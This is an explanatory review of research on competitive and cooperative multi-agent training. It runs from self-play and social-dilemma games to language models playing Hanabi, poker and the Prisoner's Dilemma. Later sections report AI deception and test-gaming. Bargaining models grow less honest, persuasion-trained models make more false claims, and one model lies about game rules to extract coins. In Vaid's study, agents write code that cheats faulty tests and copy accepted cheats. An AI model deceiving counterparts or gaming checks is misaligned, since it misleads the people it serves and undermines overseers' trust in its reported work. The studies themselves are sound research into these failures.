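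In the 1990s, self-play produced TD-Gammon, the first program to compete with human experts at backgammon. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program of 2017, rediscovered several standard human corner sequences, then dropped some of them for new variations. Leibo and colleagues thought that self-play seemed able to keep producing new ideas in games as large as Go and chess.

### Where competition stops teaching

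Self-play can also lead agents to repeat the same strategies without improving. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that favours rock teaches its opponent to favour paper, so the learner switches to scissors and the opponent to rock, and the cycle continues. This can also happen in larger games if an agent forgets how to beat its earlier versions. Designers therefore make agents play against a large and varied set of past versions as well as the latest one.

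*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proved that if each player can send the other n bits of information through its moves before the game is decided, the game contains a cycle of at least 2ⁿ strategies, in which each beats the one before it and the first beats the last. The proof gives every strategy a number, which it encodes in its opening moves. Each player reads the other's number, looks up in a table who should win, and then plays to win or to lose. The table can assign wins in any pattern, including a cycle. This construction gives a cycle of 47 strategies in noughts and crosses and at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ in Go.

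The proof relies on strategies that lose on purpose according to a table, which people don't do, so it shows that cycles exist but not that learners fall into them. Czarnecki and colleagues therefore also sampled strategies from real games, mostly by running standard search programs at different strengths. The groups of strategies that beat one another in circles were largest at intermediate skill and small at the highest and lowest levels, like the outline of a spinning top. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same shape in more than 10,000 online games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

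In a simple experiment, researchers trained a population of strategies by repeatedly replacing its oldest member with the weakest strategy that beat the population on average. Small populations got stuck in cycles, but those above a critical size reached the best strategies in almost every real game. This helps explain why the most successful programs for complicated video games trained against many different opponents. Researchers are still developing population methods for such games, for example in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026).

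In the spinning-top model of games, few good styles of play remain at the highest levels of skill. This helps in training an agent to win, because training eventually has fewer styles to cover. But it may limit how long agents keep inventing new strategies, because opponents who play in only a few ways pose few new problems.

### Apples, wolves and fines

DeepMind researchers had meanwhile been studying agents in mixed-motive games. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues objected that the Prisoner's Dilemma treats cooperation as a single choice. In life, people also have to learn how to cooperate or cheat, and one may be harder to learn than the other. The researchers built two small video games in which two agents learned by trial and error, each for its own reward.

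In Gathering, the agents collect apples that grow back after a while. Each agent can fire a beam, and two hits temporarily remove the rival from the game. A hit earns no points, but the remaining agent can take all the apples. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey, and a catch is worth more if both are close by.

| | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish behaviour | Shooting the rival | Hunting alone |
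| Cooperative behaviour | Leaving the rival alone | Hunting together |
| Harder to learn | Shooting | Hunting together |
| Effect of a larger neural network | More selfish | More cooperative |
| Effect of giving future rewards more weight | More selfish | More selfish |

Agents in Gathering became aggressive when apples were scarce and were mostly peaceful when apples were plentiful. The researchers then matched aggressive and peaceful agents against each other and recorded the scores. In some settings of both Gathering and the hunting game, the scores formed a Prisoner's Dilemma, so a payoff table alone could not have predicted that a larger network would make agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in the hunting game. Agents used the extra capacity for whichever behaviour was harder to carry out, which was aiming at a moving rival in Gathering and coordinating a hunt in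 the other game.

This result suggests that either rivalry or cooperation could create a demand for greater intelligence, depending on which takes more skill in a species' way of life. Foresight did not favour cooperation in these games either. In the repeated grooming game, a monkey that cares about future meetings does better to cooperate, but in Gathering, shooting a rival also brings a benefit later.

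In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), Hughes, Leibo and colleagues asked what would make selfish learners cooperate in groups of five. In their Harvest game, apples grow back faster when other apples are near, and never grow back in an area stripped bare. In Cleanup, waste builds up in the water supply and stops apples from growing, and an agent earns nothing for clearing it. Agents rewarded only for their own apples failed in both games.

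The researchers then changed the reward, using an economic model of people who dislike inequality. For five agents it is

U = r − (α/4) × A − (β/4) × B

where r is the agent's own recent reward, A is the total amount by which others are ahead of it, and B is the total amount by which others are behind it. The α term works like envy and the β term like guilt. The strongest results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

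An agent can also fine another, which lowers its own reward by 1 and its target's by 50. Suppose one agent has taken 30 apples and the other four have 10 each. An envious agent among the four, with no guilt term, has U = 10 − 1.25 × 20 = −15. If it fines the leader, its reward drops to 9, the leader's drops to −20, and the three remaining agents are each 1 ahead of it. Its U rises to 9 − 1.25 × 3 = 5.25, even though the fine gains it no apples.

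In Harvest, a single envious agent among the five could police the others well enough to keep the apples growing, though the group lost a large share of its reward to fines. Envy did not help in Cleanup, because fining agents for taking apples doesn't teach them to clear waste. Guilt did help there. When all five agents were prone to guilt, two regularly cleaned, and the group collected many apples without losing reward to fines. But guilt worked only if most of the group had it, because selfish agents could exploit the guilty ones. Wrangham had made much the same objection to theories in which friendliness spreads with nothing to restrain unfriendly individuals.

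The benefit of the added reward disappeared when the researchers delayed it. They concluded that envy and guilt work as an early warning by making over-harvesting unpleasant long before the apples run out. Other researchers have continued to look for incentives that sustain cooperation, as in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026).

### Challenges from outside and from within

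In their 2019 paper, Leibo and colleagues used results like these to extend the idea of an autocurriculum beyond competition. An exogenous challenge comes from outside a learner or group, as when a rival changes its strategy. Self-play and Humphrey's ratchet both depend on exogenous challenges. An endogenous challenge comes from within a group, when what benefits one member harms the whole, as with a cancer cell in a body or a herder who overgrazes a shared pasture.

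No single herder can solve the problem by holding back, because the other herders' animals will eat the grass anyway. The group needs what Leibo and colleagues call an institution, a system of rules, norms or beliefs that changes what is worthwhile for everyone. For example, the group might punish people who overgraze. But punishing takes effort, and each member would rather leave it to somebody else, which creates a new dilemma over who enforces the rule. Appointing guards raises the question of who checks the guards. If every solution creates a new dilemma, a group could face a long series of problems that grow in scope, even without an outside rival. Leibo and colleagues argue for this pattern but do not prove it, and they list formalizing it as an open question.

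Other animals have rivals and social dilemmas too, so autocurricula alone can't explain why only humans accumulated so much knowledge. Leibo and colleagues suggest that humans escaped the cycles because their cultures have long memories. They propose two feedback loops, one driven by exogenous challenges and the other by endogenous ones.

In the cumulative culture loop, a growing population competes for limited resources, which pushes people to invent. Others copy the inventions that help them survive, so the population grows and competition increases again. Larger populations are also less likely to lose a skill by accident, for example when the only master of a craft dies. The loop continues until the environment can't support more people.

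The self-domestication loop is Wrangham's execution hypothesis, restated as a process that could run in a computer. It starts from the same growth but needs no scarcity:

1. A larger population gives people more opportunities to break norms and live off others' work. One such violation is reactive aggression, particularly by young men.
2. The group punishes aggressive individuals, often by killing them, and reactive aggression declines over the generations.
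3. People become more tolerant of non-relatives, which creates opportunities for better communication and eventually for language.
4. Better communication makes it easier to agree on a punishment and to spread accurate gossip about who deserves it. Enforcement improves, which returns the loop to the second step, and the society can go on adding institutions.

Leibo and colleagues did not simulate this loop. The closest experiment used the Harvest game, in which some agents learned to punish and others learned to avoid punishment. It included the punishment in the second step, but it had no selection over generations to make later agents start out calmer, and its agents had no language to improve. The paper also left open how to simulate either loop, and whether the biology supports the loops is a separate question.

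### Can two rivals keep inventing?

Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024), again including Leibo, turned these ideas into a stronger claim about competition in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*. They start from the premise that a learner needs a continuing supply of new data. Large language models learn from a fixed record of human culture, and an agent alone in a small world soon repeats the same actions. They want compounding innovation, in which each invention creates opportunities for the next.

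They accept that arms races produce a succession of skills. But they cite the spinning-top result to argue that, in two-player zero-sum games, the set of worthwhile strategies shrinks as skill rises, until players encounter little that is new. They conclude that compounding innovation "appears to only be possible outside of the two-player zero-sum case". Other kinds of interaction, such as friendship, copying, bargaining and division of labour, might keep enriching an agent's experience.

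The evidence from Czarnecki and colleagues does not fully support this conclusion. They found the narrow top in games that people enjoy playing, not in every zero-sum game. In Blotto, where two players secretly divide their troops among several battlefields, the number of strategies a player needs to mix kept growing with skill. Much of that variety is just the same division of troops in a different order, but it shows that zero-sum payoffs alone do not make the number of strategies shrink. How much the limit matters in practice also depends on how far a learner is from the top. In Go, agents had enough room to improve that human experts learned new moves from them.

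Like competitive games, other games may have limits. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues say that existing simulations of social dilemmas also usually settle into a fixed pattern or a cycle, and that each mechanism they discuss has had only partial success by itself. They suggest combining the mechanisms.

They also see a danger in self-domestication, which the 2019 paper had said drove progress. When a group gains control over its members, they often become simpler, as worker ants did. The researchers count the small brains of domestic mammals as a similar change that humans may share. A group of tame agents might therefore cooperate better and invent less.

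### Partners who have never met

Cooperative training has its own weakness, which *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates with a ten-lever game. Two players who can't communicate must each pull a lever. If they pick the same one, both get its reward, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers give a reward of 1.0 and one gives 0.9.

In self-play, a pair of agents soon settles on one of the nine better levers and scores 1.0 every time. A second pair, trained separately, does the same, but each pair's choice is arbitrary because nothing distinguishes the nine levers. If an agent from one pair then plays with an agent from the other, they match about one time in nine and average 1/9 × 1.0 = 0.11. They would have scored 0.9 if both had chosen the odd lever, which agents can identify without having trained together. Agents learn to avoid that lever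 in self-play because partners who have practised together score more by agreeing on any of the others.

Cross-play means testing an agent with partners it was not trained with. To prepare agents for it, Hu and colleagues proposed other-play, in which the training program shuffles the labels of interchangeable things separately for each agent. In one example, two agents each choose one of ten levers and are rewarded only if they choose the same one. Nine levers give a reward of 1, and the odd one gives 0.9. Under other-play, an agent that always pulls lever 4, one of the nine, matches its partner one time in nine and earns 0.11 on average. Agents that pull the odd lever always match and earn 0.9, so they learn to pull it. They would do so as long as its reward was more than 0.11.

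They tried the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see one another's cards but not their own and can give only limited hints. The maximum score is 25.

| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with separately trained partner |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play, also learning to predict whether a card is playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
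| All of these together | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play agents had developed private codes. One agent hinted at a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", and its new partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play with two of the agents. People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and lost all their lives in 45% of games. With a self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85% of games. That self-play agent had scored 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in the random numbers used in training, so its score with near-copies was a poor guide to how it would do with people.

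Other-play requires someone to specify which things are interchangeable, and it can't help if there is no odd lever to choose. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes the proof that other-play is optimal as informal and sets up a more rigorous version of the problem. Later work includes *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026).

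### Cooking with people

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explain why the same flaw had not harmed programs that beat people at Go. An agent trained by self-play expects everybody to play as well as it does. In a zero-sum game, an opponent's mistakes help the agent. In the paper's example, the agent picks the option that guarantees it 3 points against a perfect opponent, and gets 7 if the human blunders. When players share a common payoff, a partner's mistakes hurt both of them. In the example of this kind, the agent picks the option worth 8 if its partner plays correctly, but if the human does something else, both get 1, the worst possible result.

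They tested this in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it, and both receive the same reward. They recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and trained a network to imitate the players. They then trained agents to work with that network and compared them with agents trained by self-play or within a population of other agents.

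Sixty people each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the imitation human did better than the other two types in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two. The difference was smaller than in simulation, probably because people learned to work around their partners' habits.

The other agents had fixed habits. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they moved as if everyone would walk in the same direction, and kept bumping into their human partner until the person gave way. In another kitchen, the self-play agent used only one of two pots and waited beside it while its human partner filled the other. Training in a population did not fix this. Its members learned together and could share the same conventions, so the variety was less useful than it seemed.

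Later methods tried to train agents with partners that differed in ways that matter. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), an agent trained with varied partners still ignored a player who wanted to cook tomatoes, and spoiled the soup by adding onions. Its partners had differed in skill and habits, but apparently not in what they liked. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent on deliberately different conventions. With 25 human users in the ring-shaped kitchen, it scored higher than an expert human partner did, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.045). So cooperative training can produce good partners for people, but a shared reward alone is not enough.

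### Melting Pot

By the early 2020s researchers had many separate games but no common test. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) provided one, with more than 50 game environments and 250 test scenarios. Some of the environments are zero-sum or common-payoff games, but most have mixed motives. A group of agents can train in an environment without limit. The test then mixes some of them with agents they have never met, and measures only the reward the trained agents earn. When strangers are in the majority, a trained agent may have to notice and follow their customs. When strangers are in the minority, the trained agents have to keep cooperating with each other despite them.

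The researchers trained agents with three learning methods, for a billion steps each. They also trained versions in which all players shared the reward equally. On average, these prosocial agents did worse than selfish ones. A shared reward makes it hard to tell whose action earned it, and an agent can collect it while doing nothing.

But in the Melting Pot version of Cleanup, only prosocial agents did significantly better than agents acting at random. They also did best in a Prisoner's Dilemma and in some shared orchards. Agapiou and colleagues conclude that, to do well everywhere, a method would have to produce agents that balance self-interest and generosity according to the situation.

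Some failures were unrelated to whether a game was competitive. Trained agents scored close to random in a cooking game modelled on *Overcooked*, a game based on rock-paper-scissors, and a team game of capture the flag. In one set of cooking scenarios, an agent that moved at random did better than any trained agent because it stayed out of the way of competent strangers. Agapiou and colleagues had not tuned their methods carefully, so these scores are a starting point and may not be the best the methods can achieve.

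Each agent was also tested in the environment where it had trained, with only its companions changed, so the results show which rewards help agents deal with strangers in a familiar game. The biological argument depends on whether cooperation makes better general learners than rivalry does. To find that out, researchers would have to train similar agents in different kinds of game and then test them all on tasks that none had seen, as some have since tried with language models.

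## Competitive and cooperative training of language models, 2024 to 2026

The agents in Melting Pot learned from scratch and were tested on a familiar game with new players. A large language model first learns to predict text, including much of what people have written about poker, bargaining and betrayal. After training it further on games, researchers can test it on unrelated mathematics or science questions. Since 2025 several teams have done this, mostly with zero-sum games.

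### Zero-sum games and mathematics tests

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, used noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (a betting game with three cards) and a short negotiation. They scored even the negotiation as a win for one side and a loss for the other. Training works as follows:

1. The training program picks a game and describes the position in words.
2. The model writes out its reasoning and then a move. It next does the same for the other side, so a single model plays both.
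3. Neither side receives a reward until the game ends. The winner then gets 1 and the loser −1, or both get 0 for a draw.
4. The program subtracts the average reward that the same role has recently earned in that game. If the first player averages 0.4, a win counts as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4.
5. The program makes the reasoning and moves that led to above-average results more likely, and the others less likely. The updated model then plays both sides again.

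Without the fourth step, the models' written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and their test scores fell.

The table gives average scores on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained models to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model.

| Model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
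| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

The first three, which gained 8 to 10 points, are base models, which have had little or no training in following instructions. Llama, which had such training, gained 2, and the DeepSeek model, which had already trained on reasoning problems, gained 1.4. A base model can improve a lot just by learning to write out its steps and finish with an answer, and many kinds of reinforcement learning (training by reward) might teach that. The large gains therefore probably overstate what zero-sum play adds to a model that can already reason.

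Liu and colleagues also trained models against opponents that never changed. Training collapsed when the opponent moved at random. Against two commercial models, the learner improved until it found weaknesses to exploit, and then stalled. It won none of its early games against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and 62.5% of its late ones. In self-play, the learner kept winning 51 or 52% of games against a slightly older copy of itself, as expected if self-play keeps the difficulty suited to the learner. These results show that a model learns more from an improving opponent than from a fixed one, but not whether it learns more from a rival than from a partner, because Liu and colleagues left cooperative games to future work.

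The habits that carried over from the games don't seem to need a rival either, since somebody playing with a partner could use them too. Late in training, the model worked through separate cases in 72% of its games and 71% of its mathematics solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. *Stratagem* (2026) objects that plain self-play mostly teaches tricks specific to one game, and its method gives extra reward for reasoning that would be useful elsewhere.

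### Learning from Hanabi

The cooperative counterpart is Hanabi, a card game in which agents trained by self-play had developed private codes that failed with new partners. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 language models on the game in teams of two to five. The best models averaged about 15 to 18 of the 25 possible points, while expert humans score more than 20. When different models played together, their score was reliably between the scores that the weaker and stronger models achieved with copies of themselves. Language models presumably avoid the self-play agents' failure with new partners because they learned their conventions from much the same human writing.

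Ramesh and colleagues then trained a small model (4 billion parameters) on recorded games, some of which included a rating for every possible move. Its Hanabi score rose by up to 156%. It also improved by 11 percentage points on a cooperative guessing game and by 6.4 points on questions about the timing of events, but it did not improve on a hard mathematics competition.

This model had already learned to follow instructions, so it probably had less to gain in mathematics than the base models in SPIRAL. It also learned from records instead of self-play. Because of these differences, the results don't establish that competitive training improves mathematics while cooperative training improves teamwork.

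### The closest thing to a fair comparison

No study seems to have trained one model on zero-sum, common-payoff and mixed-motive games with equal computing power and then given every version the same tests. The closest is *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which used self-play to train separate copies of Qwen3-4B, a model that can already reason, on noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker and Mini Hanabi, and another copy on all three. Mini Hanabi is a reduced version of Hanabi in which both players earn a point for each card either plays correctly.

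Each version then took seven tests of mathematics and knowledge in three ways: alone, in a debate between copies arguing opposite sides, and in a team of copies. Yuan and colleagues included a model trained with the SPIRAL method for comparison.

| Training | Alone | Debate | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.74% | 72.45% | 79.14% |
| Noughts and crosses (zero-sum) | 63.54% | 75.01% | 80.15% |
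| Kuhn poker (zero-sum) | 61.38% | 74.54% | 81.54% |
| Mini Hanabi (common payoff) | 62.05% | 73.70% | 81.54% |
| All three games | 62.79% | 75.96% | 82.15% |
| SPIRAL | 63.75% | 73.41% | 80.05% |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that competitive training helps most in debates and cooperative training in teams. The debate scores fit this, but the team scores fit it less well, because the poker model did exactly as well as the Hanabi model. The Hanabi model's 1.39-point lead over the noughts-and-crosses model also depends on only four answers. It got two more questions right on a 30-question test and two more on a 40-question test, which together add 1.67 points to its average.

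When the models worked alone, the Hanabi model scored between the two zero-sum models. The choice of game seems to have mattered at least as much as whether it was competitive. In both group settings, the model that had played all three games did best. Three games are too few to separate the effect of a game's payoffs from that of its other features, such as length or hidden cards.

Skills learned in competitive games also transferred to a cooperative one. On a 100-point scale, the model trained on noughts and crosses scored 50 at Mini Hanabi, compared with 56 for the model trained on Mini Hanabi itself. But a model that learned Kuhn poker from a fixed expert opponent scored zero at every other game, including a different form of poker. This supports Liu and colleagues' finding that the opponent has to change during training.

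The study has no mixed-motive game. *Same Method, Different Task* (November 2026) argues that researchers have used such games mainly to evaluate models and should also train models in them. It adds that common-payoff games leave out the main difficulty because "cooperation is only interesting when defection pays".

### How models already behave in dilemmas

Language models bring habits from earlier training to these games, and the habits vary widely. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, April 2026) reports how 25 models from seven developers played 38 games. The models behaved similarly in games of coordination and competition, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time. People playing a single round cooperate about 37% of the time.

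Affonso attributes the differences mainly to how each developer trains its models, because a model's developer was a better predictor of cooperation than its size or reasoning ability. Cooperation rates also changed between generations. Google's rose from 8.3% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% with Gemini 3 Flash. The rate for OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5%, although that series mixes two size classes. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time.

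Models with similar averages could behave quite differently at the end of a ten-round game, when nobody can retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro began at 87%, stayed above 54% through the ninth round, and never cooperated in the tenth.

In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had four open models play 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. When asked for a move without any reasoning, the three larger models always cooperated with copies of themselves, while the smallest, Llama-3-8B, almost always defected. Two larger models could keep cooperating with each other, but cooperation collapsed whenever one of them played with Llama-3-8B.

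A sensible player should stop cooperating with a partner that always defects, so this is less alarming than it sounds. It is more worrying that the cooperation depended on the words "Cooperate" and "Defect", and disappeared when Lekeas and Stamatopoulos replaced them with neutral labels. When allowed to reason step by step, the largest Llama model defected nearly every time. In Llama-3-8B, the researchers could turn near-certain defection into near-certain cooperation by adjusting the model's internal activity along a single direction. Affonso's comparison used neutral labels, so it doesn't depend on those two words.

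### Training on dilemmas

If cooperative habits are this fragile, ordinary reinforcement learning might remove them. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, using models from several families and three games: a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with disguised labels, a game in which players divide hats, books and balls, and Trust-and-Split, in which players can talk.

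In Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins. Each round, private hands of rock, paper or scissors determine which player values a coin at 10 points and which at 1. The players exchange messages, then simultaneously demand a number of coins. If the demands total more than ten, each player gets a share in proportion to its demand.

If both models always demand all the coins, each gets five, worth 50 points in some rounds and 5 in others, for an average of 27.5. If both tell the truth about their hands and leave all the coins to whoever values them more, each gets 100 points half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 50. When each model learned from its own points alone, it ended up demanding all the coins. The models were mostly honest about their hands, but this did not improve their results.

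| Reward in training | Points with its own kind | Points against a selfish model |
|---|---|---|
| Own points only (selfish) | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Both players' points added together | 49.9 | 17.5 (opponent 50.6) |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 (opponent 30.0) |

Training each model on the sum of both players' points turns the dilemma into a common-payoff game. Models trained this way cooperated very well with one another, but any other player could easily exploit them.

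The third method, Advantage Alignment, teaches reciprocity. An agent's advantage from a move is how much better it does than it could have expected. The training program weights each of the agent's moves by

A + β × P × H

where A is the agent's own advantage from the move, P is its partner's advantage, H is the sum of the agent's recent advantages (with the latest counting most), and β sets how much this extra term matters. Take the grooming game, in which grooming costs a monkey 1 point and gives its partner 3, and let β be 0.5. If things have been going well and H is 2, grooming has a weight of −1 + 0.5 × 3 × 2 = 2, so the monkey learns to groom. If H is −2, the weight is −4 and it learns to refuse.

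Reciprocity also protected the models from exploitation by other learners. Piche and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model that was kept fixed. The small model learned to claim that scissors beat rock, and the larger one, set to reason only briefly, accepted this and gave up its coins. Against a fixed model trained with Advantage Alignment, the same kind of learner did best by cooperating.

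The method is not yet dependable. Two of eight training runs ended in greedy behavior, and the same settings garbled the output of a model from another family. The trained models also took some advantage of partners that always cooperated. Training requires access to the partner's rewards, which independent developers might not share.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, produced cooperation without that knowledge, though with small networks and not language models. Their agents played a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma, half the time with another learner and half the time with a simple program that had a random fixed strategy. Nobody told the agents which kind of partner they had, so they had to infer this from the partner's moves.

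Agents trained with this varied pool learned to cooperate, while agents that met only another learner, or were told who their partner was, ended up defecting. Weis and colleagues attribute the cooperation to mutual extortion. An agent that adapts to many partners can be exploited, because a partner can teach it to give in. A new agent trained against such an adapter learned to extort it. When two extortionists met, each pushed the other to cooperate, and both learned to do so.

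The cooperation therefore came from agents that were good at reading and manipulating each other, skills central to the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis. The same skills can also give one agent an advantage over another. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that language models trained to influence how an opponent learns consistently earned more than the opponent.

### Better bargainers that lie more

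Bargaining is mixed-motive too, since buyer and seller both want a deal but disagree about the price. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) had models bargain over goods such as rice and soap, sometimes with only one side knowing the other's limit. A judge model rated honesty from 0 to 4, where 2 meant withholding information without lying. Even before special training, the better-informed side scored about 1, the rating for misleading statements that are technically true. It gained nothing by this, and the uninformed side usually got the larger share.

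Training language models for profit with reinforcement learning made them stronger but less honest bargainers. When buyer and seller trained together, sellers became aggressive and did better than buyers, and the total gain fell below its level before training. Every deal in this set-up produces the same total gain whatever the price, so more negotiations must have ended without a deal.

Such training can improve a model's skill. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter model learned to persuade and gained more than twice as much from its deals as far larger models, including GPT-5.4. But a mixed-motive game doesn't make agents considerate if each is rewarded only for its own profit.

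### Winning over an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, looked for similar side effects when models compete for customers, voters and readers. They used two open 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. For each of 1,024 real products, a model wrote two sales pitches, and 20 simulated customers, played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. The model then trained on the pitch most of them preferred. They did the same with election candidates and news stories. In a second version of the method, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments.

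The trained models won more often, by up to 7.5 percentage points over an even split. Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. GPT-4o then checked new messages for harmful content. Harmful content increased after training in nine of ten comparisons, each covering one model and one kind of harm, even though the models were instructed to be truthful.

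Most of the harmful behavior remained uncommon. False claims in the Qwen model's social media posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, the source of the paper's headline increase of 188.6%. Its rate of misleading sales pitches rose from 0.9% to 1.4%. False claims in Llama's social media posts, however, fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

The experiment also does not isolate competition as the cause. The same model wrote both rival pitches, neither in response to the other, so it was learning to please an audience that didn't check the facts. A single seller with no competitors might learn the same thing. The experiment does show that rewarding persuasion can weaken honesty.

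### Agents that copy their teammates' cheating

Working in a team doesn't prevent dishonesty. For *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty and failed correct code. They could submit honest code, report the fault, or break the instructions by writing code that cheated the test.

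Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone, compared with 33% in the first round when working in teams, before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team's instructions, which explained that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Lone agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents not given it cheated in 4 of 68.

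Once agents saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of them cheated. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat (34%) still cheated. The record showed them code that passed the test, whether or not the reviewer had approved it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

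Honest agents could limit the spread of cheating by warning their teammates. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One honest teammate's warning about the faulty test reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% still cheated despite warnings. Good behaviour depended on an agent enforcing the rule early, as in the simulated orchards where agents could fine one another.

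Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When shown a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may partly explain this, but tested only one Anthropic model. Vaid also mentions another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Unlike game-playing agents, which learn by updating their parameters, these agents had fixed parameters, and only the text in front of them changed. This limits how far the habit of cheating carries over. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly vanished (39% compared with 32%). In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.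 Vaid warns that the risk is greater where the accepted work of one group of agents shapes later agents.

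## What the biology implies for training AI, 2019 to 2026

Experiments with language models have not settled whether cooperative training produces better general learners than competitive training does. Human evolution might help, because it produced a general intelligence and researchers have a good deal of evidence about how. The argument from biology to AI goes like this:

1. Cooperation, more than rivalry, drove the evolution of distinctively human thinking.
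2. Whatever drove it in evolution would also drive it in the training of AI agents.
3. So developers should train agents in cooperative or mixed-motive environments more than in zero-sum self-play.

Both premises are weaker than they look. The theories are more useful for thinking about when cooperation matters, what sustains it and how it can go wrong.

### A motive added to an existing ability

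Even supporters of cooperation-first accounts don't think cooperation alone produced human intelligence. Burkart and colleagues attribute the social skills of marmosets and tamarins to shared care of their young, but these monkeys did no better than their closest relatives in general ability, innovation, tool use, patience or self-control. If cooperative training had the same effect on an AI agent, the agent would cooperate better but improve little at other tasks.

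Burkart and colleagues think the effect was larger in humans because shared care gave an animal that already had an ape's understanding a motive to help others. Chimpanzees, for example, may notice when somebody treats them unfairly, although researchers dispute this. An ape that also cared about its companions would object when somebody treated one of them unfairly.

For AI, this suggests that cooperative training should follow the training that gives a model general ability, not replace it. The parallel is the author's own. Developers of language models already work roughly in this order, training a model on a huge body of text before training it with rewards. Evidence from chimpanzees offers some support, since new social experience can apparently bring out abilities an animal already has without supplying those it lacks. Hrdy and Burkart report that captive chimpanzees reared by attentive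 humans as well as by their mothers are keener than wild ones to help others reach their goals. These chimpanzees also point at things they want, which wild apes almost never do, but they don't learn to talk.

However, children develop in a different order. Babies smile at their carers and take turns with them long before they can reason about much else, and Hawkes thinks that early contact with many people shapes the brain while it is still immature. A developer who imitated childhood instead of evolution would introduce cooperation at the start. The biology doesn't show whether a training run is more like evolution or childhood, so the advice to put general ability first is only a hypothesis to test.

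### Does training work like evolution?

Leibo and colleagues defend something close to the second premise. They use "adaptive unit" to mean any of an evolving species, an agent that learns from rewards, or a society whose culture changes. Evolution and learning can both refine existing behaviour, but neither is likely to hit on complicated new behaviour by chance, so both can benefit from an autocurriculum.

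The likeness is close enough to justify interest in autocurricula, but it doesn't extend to brain size. Much of the dispute about human brains concerns whether extra brain tissue was worth the energy it used. A developer normally chooses a network's size before training starts, so cooperation can't shrink it, although an agent may still learn to leave the work to its partners.

Care for others is a more serious difference. Evolution can make parents generous even if nobody rewards generosity, because children inherit their parents' genes. Under Hamilton's rule, published in 1964, a gene for helping spreads if

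rb > c

where b is the benefit to the recipient, c is the cost to the helper and r is how closely the two are related.
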